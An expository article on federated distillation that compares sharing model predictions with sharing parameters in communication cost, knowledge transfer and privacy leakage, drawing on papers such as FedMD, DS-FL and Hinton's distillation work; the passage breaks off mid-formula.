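# Sharing Model Predictions Instead of Parameters: How Much Knowledge They Transfer and What They Reveal About Private Data

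## How models share knowledge through predictions on public data

In federated distillation, participants train machine-learning models jointly by exchanging predictions. Each participant, or client, keeps its own training data and model. It sends a coordinating server its model's outputs on a public dataset, a set of inputs that the whole group may see. The server combines these outputs, and each client then trains its model to reproduce the combination. In the older and more common form of joint training, clients send their models' parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside the model, and the server averages them.

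Hospitals are the usual example. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, point out that a typical US hospital may have only a few dozen MRI images of a particular disease, which it must protect. They add that hospitals working together may each want to design their own model. Papers on federated distillation often also claim that predictions hold the shared knowledge more densely than parameters do. Whether that is true depends on what one measures.

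### Logits, soft labels and distillation

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and produces one raw score for each class it can assign. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a model with three classes produces the logits 4, 2 and −1 for a photograph of a cat.

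| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 0.876 | 0.528 |
| dog | 2 | 0.118 | 0.320 |
| truck | −1 | 0.006 | 0.151 |

Each column of probabilities is a soft label, whereas a hard label would be just the word "cat". Raising the temperature flattens the distribution without changing the order of the classes, so the truck's share rises from under 1% to about 15%.

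Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential grows by the same factor, exp(10/T), which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Softmax discards only this common offset. Anyone who has the probabilities and knows the temperature can recover the gaps between logits, because T × ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ. In the table, ln(0.876/0.118) gives 2, the gap between cat and dog. *Matching Rates and Optimal Allocation for Federated Probe-Logit Distillation* (2026), a theoretical study, fixes the offset by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities from each of them. The resulting centred logits add up to zero; for the cat photograph they are 2.33, 0.33 and −2.67.

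A client that uploads exact probabilities reveals as much as one that uploads logits, apart from one number per input. Rounding the probabilities loses more information. Rounded to two decimals, the truck's probability becomes 0.01, and the recovered gap between the cat and truck logits is about 4.5 instead of 5.

Distillation uses soft labels as training targets. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small model, the student, to match the soft labels of a larger model or a group of models, the teacher. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the cross-entropy

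L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p is the teacher's soft label and q the student's, both at the same temperature. Many papers write the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), in its place. The two differ by a term that depends only on the teacher, so they train the student identically.

The gradient of the loss with respect to each student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. If an untrained student gives each of the three classes a probability of one third, the gradients for cat, dog and truck at temperature 1 are −0.54, +0.21 and +0.33. A training step therefore raises the cat logit and lowers the truck logit more than the dog logit. With the hard label "cat", the gradients would be −0.67, +0.33 and +0.33, so the step would lower the dog and truck logits equally.

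When true labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second loss term, the cross-entropy with the hard label at temperature 1, and give it a considerably lower weight. They also multiply the soft term by T², since its gradients shrink roughly as 1/T². At very high temperatures, and with centred logits, distillation amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's. Some federated methods match logits directly, which is in effect distillation at that limit. At lower temperatures, distillation gives much less weight to matching very negative logits. This may help, since those logits can be noisy, or it may discard useful information, and Hinton and colleagues treat the choice of temperature as an empirical question.

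### Joint training by averaging parameters

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard form of federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, calling their algorithm Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, often for several passes, and returns the updated parameters. The server averages them, weighting each client by its share of the training examples, and starts the next round from the average. This works only if the parameters correspond across clients, so all clients need the same architecture and, in each round, the same starting point. McMahan and colleagues showed how much the starting point matters by averaging two digit classifiers trained on separate sets of 600 images. The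 average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier.

### One round of federated distillation

Two classifiers for the same classes give comparable outputs even if their internals differ, so their predictions don't need to be aligned first. The earliest version of this idea, which *TallyTrain* (2026) traces to Jeong and colleagues, didn't use a public dataset. Clients averaged their logits for each class and shared those averages. Itahara, Nishio and colleagues explain in *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning* why this does badly when clients hold different classes. A client with examples of only one or two classes overfits to them, so its average prediction for a class is almost the same as the hard label, which every client with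 that class already has.

In Li and Wang's FedMD, clients instead compare their predictions on shared public inputs. Before the first round, each client trains its model to convergence on the public dataset, which is labeled in FedMD, and then on its private dataset. A round then goes as follows.

1. Each client trains its model for a few epochs (passes over the data) on its private dataset. Li and Wang place this step at the end of the round and call it "revisit", but since the rounds repeat, the cycle is the same.
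2. The server picks a random subset of the public dataset, 5,000 inputs in Li and Wang's experiments, and each client runs its model on them.
3. Each client uploads the logits, with no softmax applied. For the cat photograph one client might send 4, 2 and −1, and a client whose model separates the classes less sharply might send 1, 0.5 and 0.
4. The server averages the logits input by input, nearly always with equal weights, and sends the result back to every client. For these two clients the average is 2.5, 1.25 and −0.5.
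5. Each client trains its model on the public inputs until its logits approach the average.

Li and Wang could have shared softmax probabilities at some temperature instead, but they did not expect the choice to matter much. The arithmetic above suggests this is because the two forms differ by an offset.

They tested the method with ten clients, each with a convolutional network of a different shape. In one setting, the public dataset was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and each client's private data was three images of each of six handwritten letters. The clients could learn about letters from one another only by comparing scores on images of digits. In a harder setting, which used photographs, a client whose only training examples of large carnivores were wolves had to recognise lions as large carnivores too. On average, collaboration raised test accuracy 20% above what a model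 reached alone, to within a few percent of what the same model would have reached if all the clients had pooled their private data.

Two later methods keep this cycle and change step 4. In DS-FL (Itahara and colleagues), clients upload probabilities on unlabelled data, and the server averages them and sharpens the average with a second softmax at temperature 0.1. For the two clients above, sharpening raises the average probability for the cat from 0.69 to 0.99. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) guards against malicious clients. For each public input, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most, drops the predictions farthest out along it, and averages the rest.

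The same cycle works for language models, whose "classes" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next in a text. In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026), each participant fine-tunes a shared model on its own texts, computes the logits for the next token after each public passage, and uploads them to a hub, which trains a student on the combined predictions. Each soft label has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2, while an image classifier might have ten classes.

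### What "higher information density" could mean

Recent work treats the claim that predictions are dense in information as close to common knowledge. Li, Su and colleagues write in *FedCD*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference, that most studies choose logits because these are model-agnostic and "possess higher information density". They are comparing logits with features, the activations of a network's middle layers, and they then cite findings that features often contain richer information. Other papers compare predictions with parameters directly. *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (2020) describes soft labels on public data as a way to convey the same information that parameters convey in Federated Averaging, and Qi (2025), in *Rethinking the Temperature for Federated Heterogeneous Distillation*, calls well-calibrated logits "self-sufficient carriers" for federated systems.

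Sharing predictions does not transfer literally "the same information" as averaging parameters. Chang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 clients and 10,000 public images. Clients reached 66.8% accuracy when training alone, 80.1% when sharing predictions, and 88.4% when averaging parameters. Sharing predictions therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap between training alone and averaging parameters.

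A looser version of the claim may still hold, but the phrase covers three statements that need different evidence.

- A client sends fewer numbers. This is a matter of counting, and the savings can be large: *Who to Trust?* (2025) puts one text task at about 2 MB per client for logits, against 172 MB for a method that shares model updates.
- Each example teaches the student more. Hinton and colleagues say that soft labels with high entropy provide "much more information per training case than hard targets". Their comparison is between two kinds of label, so it tells us nothing yet about parameters.
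- The receiver finds out less about the client's private data. Chang and colleagues argue that shared parameters leak everything a model holds about its training data, while predictions give an attacker only the model's outside behaviour to work with. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) also credits logit sharing with better privacy, and then presents an attack that copies a client's private model from its logits.

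These statements can conflict. If a client's predictions contained all the information in its parameters, in fewer numbers, they would expose just as much. Predictions can improve privacy only if they leave some information out, and the student does well only if it did not need that information.

The entropy of a probability distribution, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures in bits how uncertain the outcome is. For the cat photograph, the soft label has an entropy of 0.58 bits at temperature 1 and 1.42 bits at temperature 4. A hard label has zero entropy, and three equally likely classes have 1.58 bits, the maximum for three classes. Both soft labels come from the same three logits, and the gaps between those logits can be recovered from either label, so the higher entropy at temperature 4 does not mean that an observer can learn more about the model from the softer label.

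The mutual information between a quantity X and a message M, I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M), is the average drop in the entropy of X when an observer learns M. If someone thinks three classes are equally likely, and a message changes those probabilities to 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, it has removed about one bit of uncertainty. The density of M can then be defined as its mutual information with X divided by its length, so it depends on the choice of X. A set of predictions may be very dense when X is the function the student should learn, but its density may or may not be close to zero when X is the client's private records.

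*Decentralized Learning with Multi-Headed Distillation* (2022) defines how much predictions reveal about the sender's weights as the entropy of the weights before an observer sees the predictions, minus their entropy afterward. The paper says this difference is generally intractable to compute, and suggests getting a lower bound by training a second model to guess the weights from the predictions.

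Researchers often measure leakage by running attacks and counting how many succeed. The most common attack is membership inference, in which an attacker with access to a model tries to decide whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models are often more confident on examples they trained on. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, correctly identifying a person's record as training data reveals that the person was a patient there. Chang and colleagues test such attacks on equal numbers of records that were and weren't in the training data, so random guessing scores 50%.

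The attacker in most of this literature is an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to infer private facts from the data the server receives. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this behaviour "semi-honest", in clients as well as servers. In federated distillation, the server is better placed than any client because it receives each client's predictions separately, while clients receive only the average. The server also chooses the public inputs. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) treats that choice as part of the protocol, so a server can pick inputs that suit an attack and still count as "honest". The server never receives a client's model weights and does not know the model's architecture.

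## The size of what is sent

Multiplication is enough to check whether clients send fewer numbers when they share predictions. With m public inputs and C classes, a client's predictions form a table of m × C numbers. At b bits per number, the client uploads m × C × b bits in each round, while a client that shares a model with d parameters uploads d × b bits. At equal precision, predictions are smaller whenever

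mC < d

and the two payloads break even at mC = d. With 5,000 public photographs and ten classes, for example, a client sends 50,000 numbers, or 200 kB at the usual 32 bits. The parameters of ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million of them, take up about 45 MB.

The size of the predictions, on the left side of the condition, does not depend on the model, so a client can switch to a much larger model and still send the same amount. The size of the parameters, on the right side, hardly depends on the task. The ratio between the two varies widely across the experiments in *Who to Trust?*, *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* and *TallyTrain*. Predictions are smaller than parameters where the last column is above 1.

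| Task and model | Public inputs (m) | Classes (C) | mC | Parameters (d) | d / mC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers, BERT-tiny | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 4.3 million | 215 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5,000 | 100 | 500,000 | 11.7 million | 23 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2-medium | 2,048 | 50,257 | 103 million | 355 million | 3.4 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2-small | 2,048 | 50,257 | 103 million | 124 million | 1.2 |
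| WikiText-2, small GPT | 8,192 | 2,048 | 16.8 million | 5.8 million | 0.35 |

### Totals over a training run

The total sent also depends on the number of rounds. The first two rows come from *Who to Trust?*, which compares logit sharing with SCAFFOLD, which shares parameter updates and uses correction terms to stop clients drifting towards their own data. On Yahoo Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, a client sends 2,000 × 10 × 4 bytes, or 80 kB, per round. Over 25 rounds this adds up to the 2 MB already mentioned, compared with 172 MB for SCAFFOLD over 5 rounds.

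SCAFFOLD sent 86 times as much data as logit sharing, although d is 215 times mC. Logit sharing needed five times as many rounds, which reduces the ratio to 43, but SCAFFOLD's total works out to two model-sized messages per round, which doubles it to 86. If the second message is the correction term, the comparison is fair. If it is the download of the shared model, the logit total should also include the averaged predictions that each client downloads, and the saving falls to 43-fold.

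On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the logits took up 50 MB in total and SCAFFOLD's transfers 468 MB, so the reduction fell to about 9-fold. Ten times as many classes and 2.5 times as many public inputs made the logit payload 25 times larger, while the model was only 2.7 times larger. Each extra class adds a column to the table of predictions but only widens the model's last layer. With 1,000 classes and everything else unchanged, the logits would take up 500 MB, more than SCAFFOLD sent.

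With logit sharing, the best accuracy on Yahoo Answers ranged from 56.7% when each client held two of the ten classes to 62.1% when each held nine. On CIFAR-100 it ranged from 60.9% with 20 classes per client to 69.4% with 90. Reference models that had examples of every class, and as much data as one client and the public dataset together, reached 63.8% on Yahoo Answers and 70.0% on CIFAR-100. *Who to Trust?* describes SCAFFOLD's results only in words, as comparable to logit sharing or marginally better with four or fewer classes per client, and as matched or beaten by it with five or more. It calls the first case "low heterogeneity", but clients with fewer classes differ more from one another, so it is unclear whether SCAFFOLD did better with similar or dissimilar clients.

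Shrinking the public dataset to save more bytes would not have been worth the lost accuracy. On Yahoo Answers, with three classes per client, going from 500 to 2,000 public texts raised accuracy by about 17 points while adding 60 kB per round.

### Language models and the break-even point

For language models, C is the size of the vocabulary. The method in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* is called federated probe-logit distillation, where a "probe" is one of the public texts. With 2,048 probes and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, one upload is 393 MiB at 32 bits per logit and 98.2 MiB at 8 bits (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). The paper's intended settings are remote clinics and ships. Over a 352-kilobit-per-second satellite link, the 8-bit upload takes about 39 minutes and the 32-bit upload takes 2.6 hours.

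Parameter updates can be compressed too. A 4-bit update takes half a byte per parameter and an 8-bit logit takes one byte, so 8-bit logits are smaller only if the model has more than 2 × 2,048 × 50,257, or about 206 million, parameters. GPT-2-small has 124 million, and its 4-bit update is about 59 MiB, well below the 98.2 MiB of 8-bit logits. GPT-2-medium has 355 million, and its 4-bit update is 169 MiB. If the logits also use 4 bits, the break-even point falls to 103 million parameters.

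All of this assumes that a client sends every parameter. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a client trains and sends only a small set of numbers that adjust the weight matrices. In the same experiments, each LoRA message contained about 295,000 parameters. At equal precision, a message of predictions over GPT-2's vocabulary would be smaller only with fewer than six probes.

For the small GPT in the table's last row, sharing soft labels takes more data than sharing parameters. In *TallyTrain*, eight clients trained this model, which has 5.8 million parameters, and exchanged soft labels for 8,192 positions in a text, over a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. One set of soft labels was almost three times as large as the model. Sharing them used 1,268 GB of communication per client over the run, partly because each client sent its labels to all seven others. Averaging parameters in every round used 140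 GB, and the resulting model predicted the next token correctly 29.2% of the time, against 15.8% with soft labels.

### Rounding and delta coding

The simplest way to shrink predictions is to use fewer bits for each number. The scheme in *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* rounds each probability to a multiple of 1/(2ᵇ − 1), where b is the number of bits, picking the nearest set of multiples that adds to 1. With 3 bits, the multiples are sevenths, and the soft label for the cat photograph (0.876, 0.118, 0.006) becomes (6/7, 1/7, 0). With 1 bit, each probability becomes 0 or 1, so the soft label becomes the hard label "cat".

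Halving the bits saves as many bytes as halving the number of public inputs, but it reduced accuracy much less. With 51,200 public inputs, the 1-bit version was the most accurate. The paper's tentative explanation is that rounding acts as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting.

A hard label needs only log₂ C bits, because a client can send just the class number. For ten classes, that is 3.3 bits instead of 320. Delta coding reduces this further. If the public inputs stay the same, a client sends a label only where its prediction has changed since the previous round, and a zero everywhere else. As training settles, fewer predictions change and the messages get shorter.

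Parameter averaging took 671 MB of uploads per client to bring VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters, to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Soft labels took 32 MB at 32 bits, and 1-bit labels with delta coding took 0.47 MB. Since accuracy is held fixed, this is a fairer comparison than bytes per round. It leaves out the traffic needed to deliver the public dataset, on the grounds that devices could store it long before training starts. The experiment used 80,000 public photographs, which would take up about 246 MB uncompressed even at CIFAR-10's size of 32 by 32 pixels. Counting both uploads and downloads, a client that used 1-bit labels but had to download the photographs would save about 80% of the traffic of parameter averaging, instead of more than 99.9%.

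Language models tolerate rounding less well. At 4 bits, the scheme above leaves at most 15 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens with a probability above zero. In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, a student trained with this scheme finished with a perplexity of 74, worse than its initial 59. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Rounding raw logits to a fixed grid between −40 and 40 also worked poorly, because more than half of the logits fell outside that range in the first round.

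The paper's own scheme makes two changes. Each site first shifts its logits so that the largest and smallest are equally far from zero, which costs nothing, since softmax ignores a common offset. It then adds a small random number to each logit before rounding. The hub can generate the same random numbers, and subtracts them afterwards. As a result, the rounding errors average zero and partly cancel when the hub averages the sites' messages. For K sites and a grid from −L to L, the expected loss added to the averaged prediction is at most

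L² / (6K(2ᵇ − 1)²)

With four sites and L = 40, the bound is 0.001 nats at 8 bits and 0.30 nats at 4 bits (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Vocabulary size does not appear in the formula, and each extra bit cuts the bound more than fourfold. In practice, 4 bits did no detectable harm by the final round, when perplexity was 43.3, compared with 43.6 for full-precision logits. At 2 bits, perplexity rose to 65.9.

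### Sending only the class

*Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2021) applies the 1-bit idea to a blockchain, where message size matters more because every node stores every message. Clients upload class numbers, and a program on the blockchain takes the majority vote. Class numbers are whole numbers, which also suits such programs, since some cannot handle fractions.

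*TallyTrain* keeps all the votes instead of just the winner. If seven of ten clients choose "cat" and three choose "dog", every client trains towards 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Clients therefore send hard labels but train on soft ones. A vote takes one byte for up to 256 classes and two bytes for up to 65,536, while a soft label stored as 32-bit numbers takes four bytes per class.

On CIFAR-100, ten clients that voted reached 33.2% accuracy with 0.78 MB each, and ten that averaged soft labels reached 31.8% with 311 MB each. Clients that trained on the labelled public images without exchanging anything reached 32.0%, so voting added about one point and soft labels added nothing. The clients were poorly trained and their predictions were vague. Averaging ten such predictions over 100 classes gives a nearly uniform distribution, whereas ten votes can cover at most ten classes. The result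 may not carry over to accurate clients. Sending more of each prediction didn't help much on CIFAR-10 either, where accuracy was 64.8% with the top class alone and 65.3% with the top five.

Shoshani, Gabay and Hoshen (2026), in *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB*, send hard labels instead of a dataset. The transfer is one-way, from a server, and involves no private clients. Each receiving device already stores an unlabeled copy of ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14.2 million photographs. The server trains a teacher on a new task, uses it to label all the photographs, and keeps the 1% on which the teacher is most confident. It then sends the classes of those photographs and their positions in the collection, and the device trains its own model on them. After compression, the server sends 85 to 206 kB, most of which identifies the photographs.

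The student reached 96.9% accuracy on 102 kinds of flower, compared with 99.0% for the teacher. It reached 82.5% on 200 bird species, compared with 97.7%. The method depends on the stored photographs resembling the task. On images of blood cells, the student reached only 18.2%, compared with the teacher's 99.1%. Choosing the photographs on which the teacher was least confident raised the student's accuracy to 59.3%.

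Shoshani and colleagues say that soft labels are typically more effective for distillation, but too large to send. For the bird task, 32-bit soft labels for the chosen 1% of photographs would take about 114 MB. They tried two smaller approximations. In one, every photograph with the same hard label gets the same soft label, the average of the teacher's predictions for that class. In the other, the server fits a probability distribution to the teacher's soft labels for each class, and the device draws a random soft label from it for each photograph. Neither did better than hard labels. This does not show that full soft labels are useless, because neither approximation sends the teacher's actual prediction for each photograph. A sparrow that looks a little like a finch gets the same soft label as every other sparrow in the first, and a random draw from the sparrow distribution in the second.

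### What a byte count leaves out

A message's length in bits limits how much it can reveal about private data, but it cannot be used to predict how much a student will learn from the message. The clearest comparison is again in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, where four sites trained GPT-2-small for five rounds. Upload sizes are totals over all sites and rounds.

| What each site sends | Bits per number | Total upload | Final perplexity |
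|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 32 | 9.27 GiB | 30.8 |
| All parameters | 4 | 1.16 GiB | 30.8 |
| LoRA parameters | 8 | 5.6 MiB | 32.2 |
| Logits | 32 | 7.67 GiB | 43.6 |
| Logits | 4 | 0.96 GiB | 43.3 |

At 4 bits, logits used 17% less upload than parameters, but the student's perplexity was about 12.5 points worse. LoRA used less than a hundredth of the upload of 4-bit logits and still did much better. Sending logits reduced only the upload, because the hub still sent the full student model back to the sites after each round, as in parameter averaging. Predictions are still useful where parameter averaging is impossible. With two GPT-2 sites and two GPT-Neo sites, whose parameters do not correspond, 8-bit logits lowered the student's perplexity from 59.2 to 47.7.

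*TallyTrain* reports a similar limit, with accuracy about 14 points below parameter averaging on both images and text. The image result is weak evidence because it compares parameter averaging's best round on CIFAR-10 (79.6%) with the voting method's average over its final rounds (65.0%). Over its final rounds, the same parameter-averaging run reached only 60.5%. The text result does not have this problem. Voting used 0.31 GB per client and predicted 15.5% of next tokens correctly, while averaging parameters once every 200 rounds used 0.70 GB and predicted 21.5% correctly.

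For GPT-2, full-precision logits required uploading eight times as much data as 4-bit logits, but the student learned no more from them. Its learning was limited by having only 2,048 next-token predictions to learn from in each round.

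## What soft labels teach that hard labels do not

How much a student can learn from each prediction matters when it has only a few thousand of them, as in the GPT-2 experiment. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculated this for a simple setting. The teacher accepts a finite set of inputs S and gives each input a probability for every label in a finite set A. The student receives n examples, each consisting of an input sampled from a fixed distribution and a label sampled according to the teacher's probabilities for that input. The cat photograph would come with the label "cat" 87.6% of the time and "dog" 11.8%.

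The student tries to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Its error on one input is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the teacher's. If the teacher gave the cat photograph probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 and the student gave it 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the student's error would be 0.076. The overall error is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each one comes up.

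### Three learning rates

With hard labels alone, the student has to estimate the probabilities by counting how often each label appears. Each input comes up about n/|S| times, where |S| is the number of inputs. The counts have the random error of an opinion poll, which halves when the number of respondents quadruples. With |A| labels to estimate for each input, the student's error falls as

√(|S||A| / n)

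Suppose the teacher also sends the probability of the label that came up, such as "dog, 0.118". The student can copy this number instead of estimating it by counting, so it goes wrong only on labels that have not come up. A label with probability p fails to appear in m draws with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ᵐ to the probability the student misses, which is at most 0.37/m. Summing over all labels, with m = n/|S|, gives an error that falls as |S||A|/n.

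With full soft labels, a single example gives the student the teacher's whole distribution for that input, so the student errs only on inputs it has never received. The same calculation, applied to inputs instead of labels, gives an error that falls as |S|/n and does not depend on the number of labels. Zhao and Zhu prove that no student can beat any of these rates in the worst case, and that suitable students achieve them up to logarithmic factors.

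A student that receives the probability of the sampled label also needs the right loss. Weighting the usual cross-entropy for each sampled label by the teacher's probability counts that probability twice, since likely labels already come up more often. The student ends up with the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add to 1. For the cat photograph these are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.00005, an error of 0.106 that more data does not remove. Penalising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities avoids this error. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 25 labels, the student trained with the weighted cross-entropy stopped improving while the others converged.

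Zhao and Zhu connect the three cases to language models of the time. GPT-4's interface returned only text, an early GPT-3 interface also returned the log-probability of each generated token, and anyone could compute all the logits of an open model such as GPT-2.

### Counting samples and bits

With 1,000 inputs, 100 labels and a target error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, a student that sees only hard labels needs n = 10 million samples, since √(100,000/n) = 0.1. It needs 100,000/0.1, or 1 million, if it also sees the probability of each sampled label, and 1,000/0.1, or 10,000, if it sees full soft labels. The table assumes that the student already has the inputs, that a label takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and that a probability takes 32 bits.

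| What the student receives | Examples | Numbers sent | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 10 million | 10 million | 66 million |
| Sampled labels with their probabilities | 1 million | 2 million | 39 million |
| Full soft labels | 10,000 | 1 million | 32 million |

Soft labels need a thousandth as many examples as hard labels but about half as many bits, because each soft label is about 480 times larger. In general, hard labels take log₂|A| / (bε) times as many bits as soft labels, where b is the number of bits per probability and ε is the target error. This ratio is about 21 at an error of 0.01. Above an error of 0.21, hard labels take fewer bits.

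Even this saving depends on sending a separate message for each example. Since there are only 1,000 different inputs, the 10,000 soft labels include at most 1,000 different ones. A sender could likewise condense the 10 million hard labels into a table of how often each label came up for each input. Either message would contain 100,000 numbers. Soft labels mainly save queries to the teacher, which helps when public inputs are scarce or each query costs money.

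These counts are for the worst case, which for full soft labels is one very common input and many others that each come up about once in n draws. If all 1,000 inputs were equally common, about 2,300 soft labels would be enough. If the teacher is nearly sure of the label for every input, the error with hard labels can also fall as 1/n, because there is little randomness to average out.

Federated distillation differs from this setting in two ways. First, a client that sends a hard label normally sends its top class instead of a random draw, so however many times it sent "cat" for the photograph, the student would learn a probability of 1 and its error would stay at 0.124. Second, real students generalise from one input to another. Zhao and Zhu treat each input as a separate row in a table, so seeing one photograph of a cat doesn't help with the next. They leave students that generalise, or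 that start out pretrained, to future work.

### Why soft labels help neural networks

For neural networks, the measured saving is much smaller than a thousandfold. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers and language models on fractions of their teachers' training data. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels needed about a third as much data to reach the same performance as students trained on the true labels. There are several competing explanations for this saving.

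Hinton and colleagues argue that soft labels help by showing which classes are similar, since they also rank the wrong classes, such as dog above truck for the cat photograph. But Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, point out that distillation also works with two classes, where there is only one wrong class and so no ranking to learn from.

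Even with only two classes, a soft label shows how confident the teacher is. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the teacher gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99 on half the photographs and 0.6 on the rest. If it is right on 99% of the first half and 60% of the second, the soft label has 0.47 bits of mutual information with the true class. The hard label has only 0.27 bits because it does not distinguish confident predictions from uncertain ones.

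A second explanation is that soft labels act as a regulariser, discouraging the student from becoming too confident. If this were their only effect, label smoothing should work equally well. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others, without a teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-100. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the true labels.

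| Student's data, as a share of the teacher's | Accuracy with true labels | Label smoothing | Teacher's soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Label smoothing helped by about half a point throughout, so it can't explain the large gains in the middle rows. Those gains came partly from the teacher having trained on all the data, because its soft labels passed on some of what it had learned from photographs the student never saw. Clients in federated distillation likewise learn from models trained on other people's data. When student and teacher had the same data, the gain was only 2.1 points, and regularisation may account for part of it.

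The third explanation is that soft labels have lower variance. If a blurry photograph has a 70% chance of being a cat, its hard label is 1 or 0 by chance, while a soft label of 0.7 gives the student the average directly. Zhao and Zhu's rates rest on similar reasoning, but soft labels help in this way only if the teacher's probabilities are roughly right. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that less accurate models sometimes make better teachers, which lower variance can explain only if those models' probabilities are still closer to the truth. Most photographs in CIFAR-100 also have one clear label, so random labels seem too rare to explain a gain of 25 points.

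Some of Lanzillotta and colleagues' other results do fit a trade-off between the noise in true labels and the teacher's errors. They took teachers pretrained on a large collection of photographs and retrained only the last layer on a new task. With 1,020 photographs of flowers, students reached 41.4% accuracy with soft labels and 35.8% with true labels. With 75,750 photographs of food, students did better with true labels, reaching 81.8% compared with 75.1% with soft labels. The food teacher was only 70.8% accurate, and with that much data the student was better off without its mistakes. The flower teacher was 86.6% accurate, so the two tasks differ in teacher accuracy as well as dataset size.

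Another explanation, from Harutyunyan and colleagues, is that soft labels can be easier for the student to fit. They measure the difficulty of a set of targets Y by its "supervision complexity", YᵀK⁻¹Y, where K is a table of how similar the student's network treats each pair of training examples as being. Suppose two photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 1 to themselves, and one shows a cat (target +1) and the other a dog (target −1). These hard targets have a complexity of 20, because the student must separate two inputs that its network treats as nearly the same. If the teacher is unsure and gives them targets of 0.8 and −0.2 instead, the complexity is 5.1.

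Harutyunyan and colleagues bound the student's error rate by the sum of the teacher's error rate, a penalty for predictions too close to the boundary between classes, a term that grows with the complexity of the targets, and a smaller term for sampling error. Raising the temperature lowers the complexity but also pushes predictions towards the boundary, so softer targets are not always better. The proof applies to kernel classifiers, which neural networks only approximate. For students much weaker than their teachers, they found that the final teacher's predictions were often as complex as the true labels, and they got better results by training the student on predictions from successive stages of the teacher's training.

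Temperature matters even though the logit gaps can be recovered from a soft label at any temperature, because a student trained by gradient descent follows a gradient that depends on how soft the label is. Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, measured the entropy of soft labels on CIFAR-100 at a single fixed temperature. It ranged from below 2 nats to 4.5, close to the 4.6 nats of 100 equally likely classes. Some labels were therefore too sharp to give much information about the wrong classes, and others were almost uniform.

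They then replaced the soft labels with the true labels for the 5% of training photographs whose soft labels were sharpest. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points for all four pairs of teacher and student. The gains are small, but they show that soft labels are not always better than hard ones. Their own method sets a separate temperature for each photograph, in proportion to the teacher's largest logit.

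### Measuring what the teacher has left to teach

None of these explanations gives a way to measure how much knowledge a student has taken from its teacher. Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition*, propose one. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources have about a third quantity into parts. Here, the sources are the teacher's internal representation T and the student's internal representation S, and the third quantity is the correct answer Y. The teacher's information about the answer divides into

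I(Y; T) = Uni(Y : T∖S) + Red(Y : T, S)

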